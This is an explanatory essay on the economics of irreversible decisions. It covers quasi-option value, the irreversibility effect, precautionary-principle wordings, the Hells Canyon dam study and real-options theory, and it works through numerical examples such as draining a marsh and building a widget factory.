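# Irreversible losses, quasi-option value and precaution: from wild land to AI-enabled threats

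## Why losses that cannot be undone are treated separately

In cost-benefit analysis, an analyst recommends a project if its benefits exceed its costs. The method usually treats the decision as one made today, once and for all. Since the 1970s, economists have studied how this can give the wrong answer when at least one option is irreversible, people will know more later, and the decision can wait. Keeping the choice open then has a value of its own, which economists call quasi-option value. They developed the idea for forests and other wild land, and later writers applied it to factories, greenhouse gases, genetically modified crops and artificial intelligence.

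### The ordinary calculation

Suppose a landowner is thinking of draining a marsh to grow crops. Digging the ditches costs 65 units of money, which is a sunk cost because it can't be recovered. The farm will then earn either 10 or 16 a year, with even odds. The expected value of its earnings, which is the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities, is 13 a year.

Money received later is worth less than money in hand, which can earn a return in the meantime. Discounting corrects for this. At a discount rate of 4 percent, 104 due in a year is worth 100 today, and 100 due in fifty years is worth about 14. A fixed sum received every year forever has a finite value today, equal to the yearly sum divided by the rate. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, uses this formula for a factory that makes one widget per period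 forever. For the farm, it gives 13/0.04, or 325, and subtracting the 65 for the ditches leaves 260.

That 260 would be the project's net present value (expected benefits minus expected costs, with later amounts discounted to today) if the marsh were worth nothing. The standard rule is to go ahead whenever net present value is above zero.

### Degrees of irreversibility

Here, a decision is irreversible if undoing it is impossible or so costly that nobody would do it. This is the economic sense of the word, which *The Concept of Irreversibility* distinguishes from the thermodynamic and medical senses. Because it depends on cost, irreversibility in this sense is a matter of degree. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of the OECD's manual on environmental cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a primary forest cleared for farming. A secondary forest may one day grow on the same ground and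 look much the same, though its ecology will differ.

In *Quasi-Option Value*, Graham-Tomasi (1993) defines one position as more flexible than another if, for any given outlay, the decision-maker can move from it to a larger set of new positions. In the extreme case, a position is perfectly irreversible, and nothing the decision-maker does can alter what happens next. Most of the literature studies this case because it is the easiest to model, although few real decisions are so final.

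Investments can be irreversible, just as damage to nature can, and the ditches are an example. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, observes that most investment spending is largely irreversible, since a firm that has built a plant cannot simply disinvest. The OECD mentions fishing fleets, a standard example in the economics of natural resources. A trawler has few other uses if the fish run out. Both options in a choice can therefore involve something irreversible, and the prospect of learning more may then provide reasons for each.

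### Two reasons to give a permanent loss more weight

The marsh prevents flood damage worth 10 a year. If the owner drained it and somebody restored it after one year, the loss would be 10, or 9.6 if the damage is counted at the end of the year and discounted at 4%. If the marsh is gone forever, the loss at the same discount rate is 10/0.04, or 250. The permanent loss is about 25 times as large only because it lasts longer.

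Duration is a good reason to take permanent losses seriously, but ordinary discounting already accounts for it, so it requires no new theory. Duration also doesn't sharply separate permanent losses from long ones. At a 4 percent discount rate, a loss of 10 a year that is repaired after fifty years costs 215, which is 86 percent of the cost of the same loss forever. The choice of discount rate matters more than whether the loss lasts fifty years or forever. At 2 percent, the cost of the permanent loss doubles to 500, though the value of the farm's earnings also doubles. At 4 percent, the farm is worth 260 and the marsh 250, so draining the marsh has a net present value of 10, and under the standard rule the owner should drain it.

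The other reason is that an owner who drains the marsh loses both the marsh and the chance to act on what she learns later. Suppose the figure of 10 a year is an average, and the marsh is equally likely to do nothing against floods or to prevent damage of 20 a year. A survey due next year will show which is true. If the marsh does nothing, it is worth nothing and the farm is a clear gain. If it prevents the damage, it is worth 500 and draining it would be a bad mistake. An owner who waits for the survey can drain the marsh only if it proves worthless. If she has already drained it, she has a farm whatever the survey shows, and the result is of no use to her.

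Quasi-option value is the gain from being able to act on later information, provided nobody has yet taken the irreversible step. It requires all three of these conditions: uncertainty, an irreversible move and the prospect of learning. Without the survey, waiting gains nothing, although the marsh is still valued at 250 in the accounts. If the owner could restore the marsh at no cost, she might as well drain it today and restore it if the survey showed it was worth keeping. The OECD reports a dispute about which conditions matter most. Some economists think that uncertainty and learning account for most of the effect and that irreversibility matters less than its place in the literature suggests. Graham-Tomasi's version, in which changing course is merely costly, narrows that dispute somewhat, since even a modest cost of reversal makes the owner slower to respond to news.

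An analyst who doesn't keep the two reasons apart can easily count one of them twice. If the accounts value the marsh at 250, that figure already reflects the permanence of the loss. To justify a further premium for irreversibility, the analyst has to name something that someone will learn.

The second reason also does not depend on risk aversion, which economists define as preferring, for example, a sure 50 to an even chance of 100 or nothing. Even if the owner of the marsh cares only about the average result, she will do at least as well by choosing after the survey, and better if some findings would change her choice, because she can pick the best option for each finding instead of a single option in advance.

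### From option demand to quasi-option value

On this last point, quasi-option value differs from the older idea of option value. Weisbrod (1964), in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods*, asked when it is efficient to close a park. According to Reiling and Anderson (1980), in *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, he imagined a privately owned place like Sequoia National Park, whose owner can charge each visitor the most that visitor would pay. If revenue still falls short of costs, closing the park seems efficient. Weisbrod objected that some people who are not visiting now might want to visit later and would pay to keep that possibility, but the owner has no way to charge them for it. He called this willingness to pay option demand. He thought it would be significant where people buy rarely and unpredictably and where restarting production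 is very expensive. His other examples were hospitals and urban transit.

Long replied to Weisbrod in 1967 that option value was just consumer's surplus, the amount by which a good is worth more to a buyer than its price, so counting both would count the same value twice. Lindsay answered that option value was more like an insurance premium, a payment for relief from uncertainty. Reiling and Anderson side mostly with Weisbrod. They argue that option value and consumer's surplus are equal if a person is certain to visit the park, but differ if the person is unsure about wanting to visit.

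Economists eventually settled on defining option value as the option price minus the expected consumer's surplus. The option price is the most a person would pay today, whatever happens later, to keep the good available. Option value defined this way depends on attitudes to risk and can be negative. Suppose a woman will want to visit the park only if her business does well, which is an even chance, and the visit would then be worth 100 more to her than the entrance fee. Her expected surplus is 50. But she would have to pay the option price even if her business did badly, when she could least spare the money, so she may offer only 40. Her option value is minus 10. A man with the same expected surplus, who would want the park only if he lost his money and had to give up holidays abroad, might offer 60, and his option value would be plus 10.

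Analysts cannot calculate such figures without knowing a good deal about people's preferences. The OECD judges that leaving out this kind of option value causes no major error in practice.

Quasi-option value was introduced ten years after Weisbrod, in two independent papers. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, used a two-period model of developing wild land to show that uncertainty about environmental costs can reduce a project's net benefits even when the decision-maker is neutral towards risk. In France, Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) examined a plan for a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. Henry found that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will choose the irreversible course too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. He called this the irreversibility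 effect.

As Fisher later described the two concepts, the older option value is essentially static, depends on risk aversion and can be positive or negative, while the newer one is dynamic, does not require risk aversion and is never negative. The names have caused confusion ever since, and Henry added to it by using the older one in the title of his other 1974 paper, *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*. Finance also uses the term "option value", for a concept closely related to the newer one.

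Treating irreversible losses separately does not rule out irreversible acts, and Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, reminded a critic that Arrow and Fisher never claimed it did. In the original paper, irreversibility lowers a project's benefits, and the analyst then weighs the remaining benefits against the costs in the usual way.

### Two wordings of the precautionary principle

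Lawyers and diplomats approached irreversible harm differently, through the precautionary principle. This is a family of rules that allow or require action against a possible harm before anyone has proven it. The rules vary widely in strength.

A much-quoted weak form of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as "a reason for postponing cost-effective measures" to prevent environmental degradation. They may still delay for other reasons, such as a measure costing too much for what it achieves. Principle 15 also asks states to apply the precautionary approach "according to their capabilities". Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, places the Rio wording among the weakest versions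 of the precautionary principle.

The strong form of the precautionary principle comes from a meeting that the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened in January 1998 at Wingspread, the Johnson Foundation's headquarters in Wisconsin. The 32 participants were scholars, scientists, activists and treaty negotiators. Their statement, reproduced in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), applies when an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment". It calls for precautionary measures "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically", and places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public".

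Unlike Rio, the Wingspread statement does not require the harm to be serious or irreversible, or the measures to be cost-effective. Rio rules out an argument for inaction, while Wingspread calls for action and places the burden of showing that an activity is safe on whoever proposes it. Wingspread also requires an open, democratic process and an examination of all the alternatives, including doing nothing.

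Neither text mentions learning. Quasi-option value is a reason to delay an irreversible commitment until more is known, whereas under Principle 15 a lack of knowledge alone does not justify delaying protection. The two often support the same choice, since sparing the marsh both protects it and avoids an irreversible commitment. They can support different choices when the protection itself has a large sunk cost.

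### What to ask of a choice

For any choice of this kind, an analyst has to determine which option is irreversible. If a government orders every plant on a lake to install filters, the money spent on them cannot be recovered, but if it holds back, it may lose the lake. Both options may be irreversible to different degrees, and the analyst then has to compare those degrees.

The analyst also has to ask what anyone will learn, and how. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that arrives independently of a project from information that only the project can produce. The first is learning by waiting, as when biologists study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants while the forest stands. The second is learning by doing, as off the coast of California, where nobody could be sure whether the rock held oil in commercial quantities without drilling exploratory wells. If doing is the only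 way to learn, the prospect of learning strengthens the case for at least some development, which reverses the usual advice to delay. Fisher and Hanemann think learning by waiting is more common when the uncertainty is about environmental harm, but they treat this as a question of fact. They also point out that information is seldom free, and that research is a poor reason to delay if it costs more than its findings are likely to be worth.

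Waiting a year to drain the marsh would cost little. Draining it now has a net present value of 10, and the same 10 a year later is worth 9.6 today, so the delay costs 0.4 if the survey turns out to be useless. A project with a net present value of 1,000 would lose 38 in the same year. Delay therefore costs much more when the project is very good than when the decision is close. It costs more still if harm builds up in the meantime, which the OECD notes may happen while governments wait for better climate science.

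## Developing wild land: the irreversibility effect and quasi-option value

The owner of the marsh could lose 0.4 by waiting for the survey, so she needs to know how much she can expect to gain by waiting. Arrow and Fisher worked out this kind of gain in their two-period model, and *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) sets out a simpler version for a tract of wild land.

### A choice in two periods

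A planner can either preserve the land (0) or develop it (1). There are two periods, the present and the whole of the future. Development is permanent, so land she develops in the first period stays developed in the second. If she preserves the land in the first period, she can still choose either use in the second.

She knows the benefits in the first period, which are B1(0) if she preserves the land and B1(1) if she develops it. The benefits in the second period, B2(0,θ) and B2(1,θ), depend on θ, which stands for what she does not yet know, such as whether a plant on the land will yield a medicine. She wants to maximize the expected total benefit over the two periods.

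If she develops the land now, her expected total is

B1(1) + E[B2(1,θ)],

where E is the average over all possible values of θ, weighted by their probabilities. Learning θ later makes no difference to this total, because she has no decision left to make.

If she preserves the land now and learns θ before the second period, she can pick the better use for each value of θ. Her expected total is

B1(0) + E[max{B2(0,θ), B2(1,θ)}],

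where max is the larger of the two amounts. If she preserves the land and learns nothing, she has to pick one use for the second period from the averages alone, and her expected total is

B1(0) + max{E[B2(0,θ)], E[B2(1,θ)]}.

Quasi-option value is the amount that learning adds to the value of preserving the land:

QOV = E[max{B2(0,θ), B2(1,θ)}] − max{E[B2(0,θ)], E[B2(1,θ)]}.

The marsh fits this model if the owner pays for the ditches with a loan at 4 percent and only ever pays the interest, which is 2.6 a year. The farm then earns an average of 10.4 a year after interest, compared with 10 for the marsh. In next year's money, the farm's earnings from then on are worth 260, and the marsh is worth either 0 or 500, as before.

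| Choice now | Expected total with the survey | Expected total without it |
|---|---|---|
| Drain the marsh | 10.4 + 260 = 270.4 | 10.4 + 260 = 270.4 |
| Keep the marsh for now | 10 + (½ × 260 + ½ × 500) = 390 | 10 + 260 = 270 |

Without the survey, the owner does slightly better by draining the marsh at once. If the survey is coming, she should wait, and the quasi-option value is 390 minus 270, or 120.

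A quicker calculation gives the same number. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, works through a case where θ has two possible values and the averages favor development. The quasi-option value is then the probability that the planner would regret developing the land, multiplied by her loss in that case. For the marsh, this is ½ × (500 − 260) = 120.

### Why quasi-option value is never negative

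Whatever θ turns out to be, the better of the two uses is at least as good as either preservation or development. The average benefit of the better use is therefore at least as large as the larger of the average benefits of preservation and development, so QOV cannot be negative.

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, the theorem that the average of a convex function's values is at least the function's value at the average. A convex function is one whose graph never bends downward. The larger of two numbers is a convex function of those numbers.

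Quasi-option value is zero when the same use is best for every possible θ. If the marsh could only be worth 100 or 200, the owner would drain it whatever the survey showed, so she would gain nothing by waiting for the result.

The irreversibility effect follows because the prospect of learning adds the quasi-option value to the worth of preserving the land and adds nothing to the worth of developing it now. Among planners who take this into account, those who would have preserved the land still will, and some who would have developed it at once will wait. Henry's planners develop too readily because they leave out the quasi-option value.

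The decision rule simplifies when expected benefits favor development in the second period. The planner expects at least E[B2(1,θ)] whether she develops now or waits, so that amount cancels out. She should develop now only if B1(1) exceeds B1(0) by more than the quasi-option value. For the marsh, the difference in first-year benefits is 0.4 and the quasi-option value is 120, so she should wait.

A large enough benefit from developing now can outweigh the quasi-option value. Suppose the government offers a subsidy of 200 to any owner who drains a marsh this year. Draining is then worth 470.4 and waiting is still worth 390, so the owner should drain, even though the quasi-option value is still 120. The economist A. Myrick Freeman had disputed that quasi-option value is always positive. Fisher and Hanemann replied in 1985 that he had confused it with the net benefit of preservation, which can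 be negative, as it is here.

They agreed with Freeman that analysts can't estimate quasi-option value on its own and then add it to a list of benefits. An analyst who works out the best response to each possible finding has already included it. Quasi-option value is the correction an analyst needs after using averages instead.

### A value of information with a condition attached

Decision theorists already had a similar concept, the expected value of information, which is how much better someone can expect to do with a piece of information than without it. In 1980, the economist Jon Conrad argued that quasi-option value was the same thing. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguished the two, interpreting quasi-option value as the value of information given that the planner preserves the land in the first period.

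The ordinary value of information has no such condition. It compares the planner's best expected outcome with the information to her best without it, even if her first-period choice differs between the two. Without the survey (and without the subsidy), the owner would drain the marsh and expect 270.4. With the survey, she would wait and expect 390, so the survey is worth 119.6 to her. The quasi-option value is slightly higher, at 120, because it is measured against waiting without a survey, which is slightly worse for her than draining.

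The two concepts can differ by much more than this. With the subsidy, the owner drains the marsh whether or not a survey is coming, so the survey is worth nothing to her. The quasi-option value is still 120 because it measures what she would gain from the survey if she waited, even though she won't wait.

Quasi-option value can therefore exceed the ordinary value of information but never fall below it. Graham-Tomasi points out that the two values were equal in Conrad's numerical example only because preserving the land was the best choice in both situations Conrad compared.

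Anyone paying for research should therefore pay no more than its ordinary value. If the owner paid 100 for a survey because the quasi-option value was 120, and then took the subsidy and drained the marsh, she would have wasted the 100.

Fisher and Hanemann suggest that economists could measure quasi-option value by asking a planner what she would pay for information that will arrive before her next decision. Economists would have to tell her to assume that she has not developed the land in the meantime. Otherwise, her answer may be the ordinary value of the information.

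### Perennial corn from a Mexican mountain range

Fisher and Hanemann use a wild grass from the Sierra de Manantlán in Jalisco, Mexico, to show how large quasi-option value might be. The grass, which researchers found through a deliberate search, is a form of teosinte, the closest relative of corn. It is perennial, so it grows back each year without replanting. If somebody had already planted the area with a modern hybrid, breeding a perennial corn from the grass would no longer have been possible.

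Fisher and Hanemann value a possible perennial corn by how much it would lower the cost of growing corn in the United States. They start from simplified versions of published supply and demand curves, which give a price of about $2.00 a bushel. In the most favorable case, the lowest price at which farmers would grow any corn falls from $1.97 to $1.25, which lowers the market price to about $1.31 and gives farmers and consumers a combined gain of $6.82 billion a year. They assume only a 25 percent chance of any gain. Averaged over all cases, the future benefit of preserving the land is $0.763 billion.

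They assume that developing the land could bring anything from a loss of $0.78 billion to a gain of $7 billion, with a 90 percent chance of some gain. The average is $3.111 billion, about four times the average for preservation.

A planner who considered only the averages would expect to develop the land in the second period. She would get the $3.111 billion in that period whether she developed now or later, so her decision now would depend only on first-period benefits, and she would develop at once if development had the slightest advantage.

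If she will learn what both uses are worth before she has to choose again, the average benefit of the better use is $3.439 billion. The quasi-option value is this minus $3.111 billion, or $0.328 billion. She should wait unless the current benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than $0.328 billion. The difference of more than $2 billion in expected future benefits is not a reason to develop now, because she can still develop the land after waiting.

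The plant is real, and the market curves are based on estimates from real data. But Fisher and Hanemann assumed the best-case cost, the 25 percent chance and all the development figures, and they treated every value within each range as equally likely. They give no figures for current benefits, so the planner can get a threshold from the example but can't use it to decide whether to develop. They also admit to "cheating", because researchers had found the grass before Fisher and Hanemann wrote the paper. They suggest treating the figure as the option value in 1976, the year before the discovery.

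The weakest input is the value of development. Fisher and Hanemann set it at the same order of magnitude as the value of preservation, but it is hard to see how a remote mountain tract could yield up to $7 billion a year. If the true figure were a few million, the average value of preservation would far exceed that of development, and the quasi-option value would be tiny. The example demonstrates the method, but it is not evidence of what anyone should have done in Jalisco.

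It also relies heavily on the assumption that the planner can learn without developing. This is reasonable for the grass, since botanists learn about it by searching and breeding, and plowing up the land would destroy what they want to study. But the $0.328 billion also includes the gain from learning what development is worth. If the planner learned only about the corn and still had to use the average value for development, the same inputs would give a quasi-option value of about $0.21 billion. More than a third of the total therefore depends on learning what development is worth without developing.

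If that kind of information comes only from use, as with offshore oil, the planner also has to decide how much land to develop to get it. In the case Freeman modeled, any amount of development reveals all the information, so a small trial plot would be enough.

### Developing part of the land

The all-or-nothing choice comes from another assumption, that benefits are proportional to the area developed, so if the first hectare is worth developing, the last is too. In practice, developers usually start with the land best suited to farming, and each further hectare of wild land lost matters more than the one before.

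Graham-Tomasi allows for this and finds that the irreversibility effect still holds in his model. Suppose the marsh covers 100 hectares and draining 60 of them looks best on average. The survey may show that the owner should drain 90 hectares, or only 30. If the answer is 90, she can drain the other 30 next year. If it is 30, she has drained 30 hectares too many and can't restore them. Draining the 60th hectare adds almost nothing to her expected benefits this year, so by leaving it alone she gives up very little and avoids a possible permanent loss. She should therefore drain fewer than 60 hectares now, as long as there is some chance that she would later want fewer.

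Quasi-option value is harder to use, though, when the owner can drain part of the marsh. When the choice is all or nothing, quasi-option value can serve as a tax. If the government charged 120 for draining the marsh, even an owner who had forgotten about the survey would make the right choice. When she can drain part of it, the right tax per hectare depends on the expected loss from the last hectare drained, while quasi-option value is the total gain from learning. Graham-Tomasi proposes calling the per-hectare tax the quasi-option tax. Hanemann also found that some of his conclusions need modifying when any share of the land can be developed. For other continuous choices, such as how far to cut greenhouse gas emissions, the irreversibility effect itself can fail.

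The model also assumes that the planner cannot use information once she has developed the land. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, drop this assumption in a three-period model in which the planner learns a little more each period. Their example is a polluted lake. If nutrients build up for too long, another species may replace the trout, which may then never recover, even in clean water. Here the irreversible choice is to do nothing. If information has some value after either choice, the correction is its value after one choice minus its value after the other. The correction can be positive or negative, and it favors whichever choice leaves the planner better able to use what she learns.

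### The dam in Hells Canyon

The best-known early study of an irreversible development concerned Hells Canyon, on the Snake River in the northwestern United States, the deepest gorge in North America. Three rival developers wanted to build a dam there. According to Banzhaf's history, published by the research institute Resources for the Future, the Federal Power Commission chose the plan of a group of private utilities. In 1967, the Supreme Court sent the case back and told the commission to consider whether any dam was in the public interest. John Krutilla, an economist at the institute, joined the case as an expert in 1969.

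Krutilla and his colleagues published their analysis in two 1972 articles, *The Economics of Environmental Preservation* (Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti) and *Evaluating Benefits of Environmental Resources with Special Application to the Hells Canyon* (Krutilla and Cicchetti). They estimated that recreation in the undeveloped canyon would be worth $895,000 in the first year, with $420,000 from 84,000 days of fishing at $5 a day and the rest from hunting. A conventional analysis put the benefits of the dam at $2.9 million a year, more than three times as much.

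The economists argued that this comparison was misleading because the two benefits would change in opposite directions. The benefit of a hydroelectric dam is the money it saves over the cheapest alternative source of power. Better technology was making power from other plants cheaper, so the saving would shrink. Conventional methods overstated the dam's gross benefits by only 5 to 11 percent, but correcting this cut its net present value by about half, because the dam was only slightly cheaper than the alternative. At a discount rate of 9 percent, the dam's net present value was $13.8 million.

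The value of the canyon would grow, since more people wanted to visit wild places and nobody could make another Hells Canyon. In the main calculation, the number of visits people wanted to make grew by 10 percent a year until the canyon reached its capacity after 20 years, and then more slowly. The amount they would pay for a given number of visits grew by 5 percent a year. With this growth, a yearly benefit that started at $1 had a present value of about $172. Preservation therefore needed first-year benefits of $80,122 to match the dam, and the estimate of $895,000 was about 11 times as large. The economists also tried other growth rates and discount rates of 8 and 10 percent. The highest first-year benefit needed to match the dam was $147,422.

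None of this work used quasi-option value. Krutilla and Cicchetti list the option value of the canyon's rare geology and ecology among the losses they did not evaluate, and explain that they could reach their result without it. Fisher and colleagues mention in a single passage that uncertainty may call for a further adjustment against development, but they do not pursue the question.

Irreversibility also matters in Fisher and colleagues' argument because it rules out a temporary dam. If engineers could remove a dam and restore the canyon at no cost, it might make sense to build one while its benefits were high and take it down later. Since they can't, the planner has to compare the dam's entire future with the canyon's. Because the dam's benefits were falling relative to the canyon's, Fisher and colleagues concluded that it should be built immediately or not at all. Their argument requires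 a forecast that people will later wish they could undo the dam, but it does not require anyone to learn anything.

The result therefore depends on the forecast. If recreation had stayed at $895,000 a year forever, its present value would have been $9.9 million, and the dam would have been worth more. Growth of about 2.5 percent a year, far below what the economists assumed for the early decades, would have been enough to make preserving the canyon worth more. If the commission had doubted even that much growth, it could have counted visitors for a few more years before licensing a dam. The gain from being able to act on those counts would have been a quasi-option value.

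## Building a factory or drilling a well: real options

A firm deciding whether to build a factory faces much the same problem as a planner deciding whether to develop wild land, except that the irreversible loss is the firm's own money. A steel plant can only make steel, so if demand for steel collapses, the plant loses its value to every possible buyer. Pindyck adds that one firm's advertising is useless to another, and that even trucks and computers, which any business could use, resell for well below their original price. A government that pays for a defence against one kind of attack sinks its money in the same way.

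A firm that can delay building a factory or drilling a well holds a real option, the right but not the obligation to invest later. The name comes from finance, where a call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price. The holder profits if the share rises and can decline to buy if it falls.

### A factory that can wait a year

The standard example comes from *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), a textbook by the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. A factory costs $1,600, all of it sunk, and makes one widget a year forever at no running cost. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will rise to $300 or fall to $100, with even odds, and then stay there. The interest rate is 10 percent.

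If the firm builds today, it earns $200 at once and an average of $200 a year from next year on. Those later earnings are worth $2,000 today. Subtracting the cost from the total leaves a net present value of $600, so under the standard rule the firm should build.

The firm could instead wait a year. If the price falls, a factory will be worth $1,100, less than it costs, and the firm won't build one. If the price rises, the factory will be worth $3,300 and the firm will gain $1,700. Half of $1,700, discounted by one year, is $773, compared with $600 from building now. The firm should therefore wait, and the right to do so is worth the difference of $173.

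The $173 has three parts. By waiting, the firm loses the first year's revenue of $200. It saves about $145, because $1,600 paid next year costs only $1,455 in today's money. It also avoids an even chance of owning a factory worth $500 less than it cost, which is worth $227 today. (These figures are rounded, so sums can be out by a dollar.)

The gain from waiting depends on how bad the bad case is, not on how high the price might rise. If the price might rise to $1,000 instead of $300, the factory would be worth far more, but the increase would be the same whether the firm built today or waited, so the gain from waiting would still be $173.

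The value of waiting doesn't depend on risk aversion either. Pindyck considers a firm that insures itself by selling widgets in advance at a fixed price. With the right number of these contracts, the firm's gain on them when the price falls equals the factory's loss. Building today is then worth $600 with certainty, but this is no more than it was worth without the contracts, and waiting is still worth $773.

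In Pindyck's earlier version of the example, every amount of money is half as large, so building now is worth $300 and waiting is worth $386. He calculated that the firm would build at once only if the factory, worth $1,100, cost less than $642 instead of $800, or if it still cost $800 but the chance of a price rise were above 88 percent.

All of this assumes that the firm can wait. If a patent or a mineral lease is about to expire, or a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one factory, the choice may be to build now or never. The standard rule is then correct, and the firm should take the $600.

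### How far value must exceed cost

In the factory example, all uncertainty ends after a year. But most prices keep moving, so a firm can always learn more by waiting longer. Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel worked out when a firm should stop waiting in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982).

Let V be the value of the finished project and I its sunk cost. The firm can see V today, but V changes by an unpredictable percentage in every short interval, as a share price does. The model has three other quantities:

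- σ, the volatility, is the standard deviation of the yearly percentage changes in V.
- r is the interest rate.
- δ, the payout rate, is the income the finished project yields each year as a share of its value. The firm misses this income while it waits, so δ measures the cost of delay.

The firm should invest when V first reaches

V* = b/(b − 1) × I,

where b is the positive solution of

½σ²b(b − 1) + (r − δ)b − r = 0.

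Solved for b, this is

b = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √([(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²).

The number b is the percentage by which the option's value rises when the project's value rises by 1 percent. Pindyck shows that while the firm waits, the option is worth aVᵇ, where a is a constant. At the threshold V*, the option must be worth what the firm gets by using it, so aV*ᵇ = V* − I. A small rise in V must also add as much to the option as to the project, so abV*ᵇ⁻¹ = 1. Otherwise the firm would do better with a different threshold. Multiplying the second equation by V*/b gives aV*ᵇ = V*/b. Combining this with the first gives V*/b = V* − I, and the rule follows.

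When the interest rate and the payout rate are equal, the equation for b simplifies to b(b − 1) = 2r/σ². At 4 percent interest and 20 percent volatility, the right-hand side is 0.08/0.04, or 2, so b is 2 and the project must be worth twice its cost. The table gives the required multiple for other volatilities, and for a payout rate of 8 percent with the interest rate still at 4 percent.

| Volatility | b (payout 4%) | Required multiple (payout 4%) | Required multiple (payout 8%) |
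|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.37 | 1.42 | 1.11 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.39 |
| 30% | 1.57 | 2.76 | 1.78 |
| 40% | 1.37 | 3.73 | 2.28 |

These corrections are large. At 20 percent volatility and a 4 percent payout, a project worth one and a half times its cost has a net present value of half its cost. The firm should still wait, because the option to invest is worth slightly more, at 0.56 of the cost. Pindyck considers volatilities of 20 and 30 percent conservative for many projects.

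The payout rate matters about as much as the volatility. Doubling it to 8 percent removes more than half of the premium over cost in every row. If it were zero, waiting would cost nothing and the firm would never invest. If it were very high, the multiple would approach 1, as in the standard rule. People who quote "twice its cost" as a general rule for irreversible decisions are assuming a particular cost of delay, usually without saying so.

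The formula also assumes an option that never expires, and it needs a discount rate. If investors trade an asset whose price moves with the project's value, such as oil or copper, the rate can be derived from market prices. Without such an asset, Pindyck points out, there is no theory for choosing the correct rate unless one makes restrictive assumptions about people's attitudes to risk. His example is a new product unrelated to any existing one, and the value of a wild canyon is surely another.

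### The dispute over the two option values

The economists who studied factories and those who studied wild land had worked separately, but Fisher argued that they had found the same thing. He put the benefits of developing land into Dixit and Pindyck's equations and arrived at the formula for quasi-option value. He wrote that this gave environmental economists a "license" to borrow from the much larger body of work on real options.

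In 2005, Mensink and Requate replied that the two values are generally different, and the factory is enough to show it. It involves four totals:

| What the firm does | Expected net value today |
|---|---|
| Build now | $600 |
| Wait, learn the price, then decide | $773 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then build | $545 |
| Never build | $0 |

The real-option value of $173 is the gain from waiting and learning over the better of building now and never building. The quasi-option value of $227 is the gain from waiting and learning over waiting without learning. The two differ by the $55 a firm would lose if it waited and learned nothing. Mensink and Requate call the effect of waiting without learning the pure postponement value, which is negative here.

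Fisher's mistake was in the last step, where he subtracted one total from another and cancelled the terms they had in common. Each total was the larger of two amounts, so the terms cancel only if waiting is the better choice both with the news and without it. Here they don't cancel, because a firm that expected no news would build the factory today. With the factory's numbers, Fisher's subtraction gives 773 − 600, but his final formula gives 773 − 545.

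He also wrote that postponing gains nothing if the decision-maker doesn't learn by waiting, which isn't true in general. Suppose a widget sells for $100 this year and everybody knows it will sell for $300 from next year on. The firm gains $1,500 by building now and $1,545 by building next year, because waiting loses only $100 of revenue and saves $145 on the cost. There is nothing to learn, so the quasi-option value is zero, but the right to wait is worth $45.

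Fisher conceded in 2005 that the two values are equal only in special cases, according to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015). That paper also restates quasi-option value in financial terms. If a project is expected to make money, news is valuable because the firm can refuse to build when the news is bad. If the project is expected to lose money, the value comes from being able to go ahead when the news is good. Quasi-option value is always the smaller of these two gains, so it is greatest for projects near break-even and shrinks for very good and very bad ones. For the factory, the right to refuse next year is worth $227 and the right to go ahead is worth $773, so the quasi-option value is $227.

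### Combining the values in one rule

The exact relation comes from Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?* He adds a third quantity, the simple option value (SOV), which is the value of being able to take the step later even if nothing is learned meanwhile. For the factory, this is $545, because a firm that could not build today would still gain that much by building blind next year. Net present value (NPV) here means the value of acting now compared with never acting. A decision-maker should act now only if

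NPV > QOV + SOV.

The firm should wait to build the factory because the net present value of $600 is less than the quasi-option value of $227 plus the simple option value of $545. Comparing the net present value with the quasi-option value alone would wrongly lead the firm to build at once. The simple option value belongs in the comparison because a firm that waits can still build later, so it gives up only the difference between having the project now and having it later.

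The rule for wild land is the same rule with the simple option value subtracted from both sides, so it compares first-period benefits with quasi-option value alone. In the marsh example, draining now instead of never gains 10.4. Draining a year later would still gain 10, so the first-period benefit is 0.4, compared with a quasi-option value of 120.

When net present value is positive, the real-option value is QOV + SOV − NPV, or zero if that is negative. When net present value is negative, the real-option value is QOV + SOV, since a firm that would not have built today gives up nothing by waiting. The real-option value therefore equals QOV when, judged on averages alone, the project isn't worth doing either now or later.

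Traeger illustrates the rule with a project that costs 1 and has an even chance of returning 4 or 0. Its net present value is ½ × 4 − 1 = 1. If the decision-maker postpones it by one period, both the cost and the return are multiplied by a discount factor β < 1. If she learns nothing in the meantime, the postponed project is worth β, so SOV = β. But if she learns the return before paying, she invests only if it is 4. She then has an even chance of gaining 3, which is worth 3β/2 today. The quasi-option value is the difference, β/2.

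Waiting is better if β + β/2 exceeds 1, which means β must exceed 2/3. If the news takes a year, a β of 2/3 corresponds to a discount rate of 50 percent, so almost anybody should wait. At a discount rate of 4 percent, it is worth waiting a little over ten years for the news, even though the project returns twice its cost on average. This assumes that delay only moves the costs and returns into the future. The longest worthwhile wait would be shorter if a rival could take the project in the meantime, or if each year of delay did damage of its own.

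In another of Traeger's examples, the high return is only 2. The net present value is then zero, postponing the project without getting new information is worth nothing, and the two option values both equal β/2.

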